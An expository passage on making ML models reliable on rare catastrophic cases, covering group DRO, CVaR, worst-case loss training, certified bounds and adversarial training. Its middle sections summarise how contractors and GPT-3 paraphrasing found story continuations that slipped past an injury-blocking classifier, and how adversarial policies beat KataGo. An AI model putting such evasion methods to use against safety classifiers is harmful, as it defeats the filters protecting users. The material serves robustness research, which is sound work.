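If the expected loss is at most 0.02 in every group, it is at most 0.02 for any mixture of them. This limit doesn't depend on the ratio *q*/*p*, so it holds even if a valve manufacturer sends only questions about relief valves. During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high, much as Hedge lowers the weight of an expert that does badly.

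Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this on three datasets, each with a misleading clue. In Waterbirds, they pasted birds onto backgrounds so that most waterbirds appeared over water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. In CelebA, models had to recognise blond hair, and blond men were rare. In MultiNLI, models had to decide whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it, and words like "never" usually signalled a contradiction. The table gives test accuracy in the group with the lowest accuracy.

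| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO, all data fitted | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

Group DRO helped little on two of the datasets when training ran to the end, for the same reason that the effect of weights fades. The ordinary models already got at least 99.9% of the training cases in their worst group right, so almost no training loss was left to reduce. They failed on new cases from that group because they had fitted the few examples without learning what distinguished them.

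Strong regularisation, either stopping early or penalising large parameters far more than usual, prevents the network from fitting every training example, so higher accuracy on some groups means lower accuracy on others. Ordinary training then favours the common groups. With a strong penalty, its accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group fell to 21.3%, while group DRO with the same penalty reached 84.6%.

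After more tuning, group DRO reached 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7% on the three datasets. Sampling every group equally often, a form of reweighting, reached 88.0%, 83.3% and 64.8%. This simpler method was nearly as good as group DRO on the images, but on the sentences it did worse than ordinary training. Group DRO's average accuracy was slightly lower than that of ordinary training, by between 1.4 and 3.5 percentage points.

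These are large gains, but the smallest groups made up about 1% of the training data, whereas only one in a hundred million requests to the assistant is dangerous. An accuracy of 89% would also be far too low for the chemical tank. And the method protects only the groups that developers define, so it would miss the alloy unless someone already suspected a problem and created a group for it. *Beyond Metadata* made the same point about hospital records in 2026.

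### Training on the worst fraction

Developers can avoid naming groups by minimising *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average loss over the worst share α of cases. It equals

the smallest value, over all thresholds β, of β + (1/α) × mean of max(0, loss − β).

The best β is the loss that separates the worst share α of cases from the rest. The second term then adds the average amount by which the losses in that worst share exceed β.

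CVaR limits the mean loss in every group that makes up at least α of the cases, including groups no one has thought of. It also limits the mean loss in deployment under any shift where *q*/*p* never exceeds 1/α. In the earlier example, where questions about valves became 10,000 times as common, an α of 0.0001 would be small enough for this limit to apply.

However, the worst share α of *n* training cases contains only α*n* cases. With ten million requests and an α of 0.0001, the CVaR estimate averages the losses of only 1,000 requests. If α is lowered to match a group that makes up one in a hundred million requests, α*n* is 0.1, less than a single request. Measuring a CVaR to within about 10% takes roughly 100 cases from the tail, so that group would require a sample of ten billion requests.

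CVaR also needs a loss that distinguishes bad errors from trivial ones. If every error has a loss of 1 and the error rate *r* is below α, CVaR is *r*/α, so it ranks models exactly as the error rate does. Even with a finer loss, the highest-loss cases may be mislabeled or impossible for any model to predict. Once a network fits all its training data, even the highest-loss fraction of that data has almost no loss, so CVaR has the same difficulty as group DRO.

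### When a few rare examples are enough

In *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016) argue for training to minimize the largest loss on any single training case. They prove that a handful of rare examples can sometimes be enough for this to work, because the common examples have already eliminated most of the wrong rules.

The alloy example illustrates the argument in simplified form. Suppose 16 possible rules for pressure limits fit the ordinary requests, only one of them is correct, and each wrong rule fails on at least an eighth of alloy requests. A given wrong rule gets *k* random alloy requests all right with probability at most (7/8)^*k*. With 55 such requests, the probability that any of the 15 wrong rules gets them all right is below 1%. If one in 10,000 requests involves the alloy, a training set of 550,000 would contain about 55 alloy requests.

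The number of rare examples needed is small only if few rules still fit after the common cases and the wrong rules fail often on the rare cases. If a wrong rule could fail on only 1% of alloy requests, ruling out all 15 wrong rules would take about 730 examples instead of 55. The learner must also get every rare example right. A model with an average loss of 0.02 could fail on all 55 and still meet its target.

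Ordinary training is slow to eliminate its last training errors. In a face recognition experiment, it still had an error rate of 0.13% on the training images after 14,000 passes. With only one error in 769 images, a random batch of 64 would usually contain no mistakes for the network to learn from. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler's method draws half its examples at random and half according to weights that rise when the network gets an example wrong. It reached zero training error in about 30 passes, and its test error was 0.14%, compared with 0.35% for ordinary training.

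These results seem to conflict with those of Sagawa and colleagues, whose networks got every rare training example right but failed on new ones. The difference is in how many rules still fit the training data. A network that can memorise 56 images of waterbirds on land can fit them in many ways that don't work on new images. The theorem's first condition therefore fails for such a network, unless something else about training steers it towards the simple rule.

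Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler had also removed every image that an earlier network misclassified, which made the data unusually clean. They warn that when training minimises the largest loss, a single outlier can make the result meaningless. If one engineer's log gives a wrong pressure limit, this method will put the most weight on reproducing it. Their remedies require rare examples to outnumber outliers, and in one worked case the guarantee needs about 4,600 rare examples for each outlier.

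### Searching for failures and training on them

When the training data lacks the dangerous cases, developers can create them. In *adversarial training*, people or programs search for inputs that make the model fail, and developers add these to the training data and train again. The forecastability loss that Schwarzer and Niekum proposed in 2026 also depends on having examples of the rare failure.

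Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried this on a task where failures were easy to recognise. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one. A second model, the classifier, had to block any continuation that injured a character, and each injury it let through counted as a catastrophe. After training a first classifier on about 166,000 labelled examples, the researchers attacked it in three rounds:

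1. Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier accepted.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that still got through.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements.

The researchers retrained the classifier on the new examples after each round. On ordinary continuations, the first and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. The training therefore did no visible damage, but a test this size could hardly have detected an improvement, since two misses are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%.

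The difference appeared when contractors tried to make the classifier fail. The average time to find a failure rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 minutes to 44 without it. That is progress, but contractors could still find a failure in under an hour on average. Doubling the search time also doesn't mean that failures became half as common in ordinary use, because the contractors were testing stories very unlike ordinary ones.

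The remaining failures were generally milder. In one passage that fooled the first classifier, a character remarked that another character's injured hand was their "only one". In one that fooled the final classifier, a character who had just died saw her father beside her in the afterlife, which only implied that he was dead too. But the researchers found failures with direct injuries when they used different tricks from the contractors'. Most of the passages that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones, which suggests that training left old faults unfixed more often than it created new ones.

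Much of the low miss rate came from a very strict threshold. The classifier blocked anything it scored above about 0.2%, including roughly a quarter of harmless continuations. This hardly affected the quality of the stories, since the generator could try again. But when an engineer asks about a particular tank, there may be no other acceptable answer. The classifier was also small by current standards, with 304 million parameters. Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to do much better but to leave developers in much the same situation.

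### Beating a superhuman Go program

Go is a harder test, because a program can be far better than any human on average and still face an opponent looking for its mistakes. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations, and the number of *visits* measures how much it searches. At 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

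Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters. It first learned to trick KataGo, which was playing without search, into ending the game too early. A hard-coded rule stopped that trick completely, so Wang and colleagues trained a new opponent against the repaired version.

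The new opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, where a single move can take over an hour. It loses to amateurs but beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its own chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before it. Its average error in predicting the winner was low in games against itself and much higher for most of the games it lost this way.

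Self-play training apparently didn't fix this weakness because KataGo rarely sets such a trap when it plays itself. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness. This supports the selection argument for ordinary use, where the failure was extremely rare. But once the researchers knew about the weakness, one of them, a Go expert, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without computer help.

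### Three defences in Go

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained new attackers against each finished program. The table lists their results after the two from Wang and colleagues.

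| Program attacked | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo December 2023, trained on more of them | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo May 2024, trained on both attacks | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
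| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, the separate attacker won most games at 512 visits but very few at 4,096, and further training did not help it. Search alone is less reliable protection, since other attackers still won about half their games at 65,536 visits. The attackers also needed little computing. The one that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of what went into the program it beat.

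To a person, all the rings look alike and are about equally easy to defend against. Yet a program trained on thousands of games against one kind of ring could still lose to another with a different shape or different stones inside it. It had learned to handle particular versions of the trap, whereas human amateurs easily learn the general idea. The vision transformer also lost, which makes the type of network a less likely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, although they can't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

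These win rates cover only KataGo networks up to May 2024, playing against an opponent that can practise without limit on a frozen copy. The assistant's ordinary users are not trying to burst a tank, so for them, how often dangerous questions come up matters more than whether someone could construct one. The Go results are much closer to the problem of deliberate misuse.

### Why fixing every known failure is not enough

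After a successful repair, the old attack fails because the model was trained to resist it, so this failure gives little information about other attacks. KataGo lost none of 50 games, but a retrained attacker still won nearly half its games.

The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough idea of what a search has missed. Suppose testers report 200 dangerous answers from the assistant, and 40 of them are the only example of their kind. If the same search continued, about 20% of the next failures it found would be of new kinds. Retraining on all 200 answers may fix every known kind without fixing the undiscovered ones.

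Even this estimate covers only failures that the same testers would find using the same methods. When the researchers in the story experiment changed tactics, they found worse injuries than the contractors had. Training on one wording of the tank question may also do little to prevent harmful answers to other wordings, since Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can greatly change how likely a harmful answer is.

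Tseng and colleagues still think a large enough collection of varied attacks might eventually cover everything that matters, if developers could generate the attacks with much less computing. Defending against any fixed attack took little computing, and in the nine-round experiment the attackers used 18 times as much as the defences. The required size of the collection is unknown.

### Proofs that cover a whole region

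An attack shows that the worst-case error is at least as bad as the failure it found. A *certified bound* proves that the error is no worse than some value for every input in a stated region.

One way to bound a network's output is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. For example, a tiny network might receive a number *x*, compute *A* = max(0, *x*) and *B* = max(0, *x* − 1), and output *A* − *B*. If *x* can be anything from 0 to 2, then *A* lies between 0 and 2 and *B* between 0 and 1, so the output must lie between −1 and 2. If any output below 2.5 is safe, this proves that the network is safe for the infinitely many inputs in that range without testing any of them.

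However, the true outputs only range from 0 to 1. The calculation gives a wider range because it assumes *A* and *B* can vary separately. If the safety limit were 1.5, the network would be safe, but this method could not prove it. The gap between the calculated range and the true one tends to grow with each layer, and tighter calculations take more computation, which makes large networks hard to certify.

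Adversarial training can also target a stated region, but without a proof. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, describe the usual objective as minimising

the mean, over training cases, of the largest loss under any allowed change to the case.

For an image, an allowed change might alter each pixel slightly. Training has to search among the allowed changes for the one that causes the largest loss, and Uesato and colleagues showed that the search can miss it. Training against the largest loss also tends to lower accuracy on unaltered cases. For some problems that are learnable in the ordinary sense, no amount of data is enough to learn a model that withstands every allowed change.

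Robey and colleagues therefore require a low loss on all but a small share ρ of the allowed changes. They prove that this can avoid much of the lost accuracy and extra data that come with guarding against every change. On a standard image dataset, their method beat the alternatives by six percentage points when models had to withstand 99% of changes. This compromise is sensible if the changes arise at random, but less suitable for catastrophes, because the exempted 1% could contain every disastrous input, and an attacker would look for those inputs.

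A certificate has no such exception, but it applies only within its region. Small changes to pixels or numbers are easy to specify, but there is no comparable way to list every question an engineer might ask about a tank. A region drawn around questions on common steels leaves out the alloy. The certificate also shows only that the answer stays the same throughout the region, not that it is right. If the assistant gives the wrong limit at the centre, it will give the same wrong limit throughout the region.

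Developers might do better to calculate pressure limits with a small separate network than with the language model. A network with only a few numerical inputs, such as wall thickness, temperature and composition, would be much easier to certify over a stated range, and the assistant could refuse to give a limit for any tank outside that range. The language model would still have to interpret the engineer's question correctly and pass on the right numbers, and the certificate would not cover that step.
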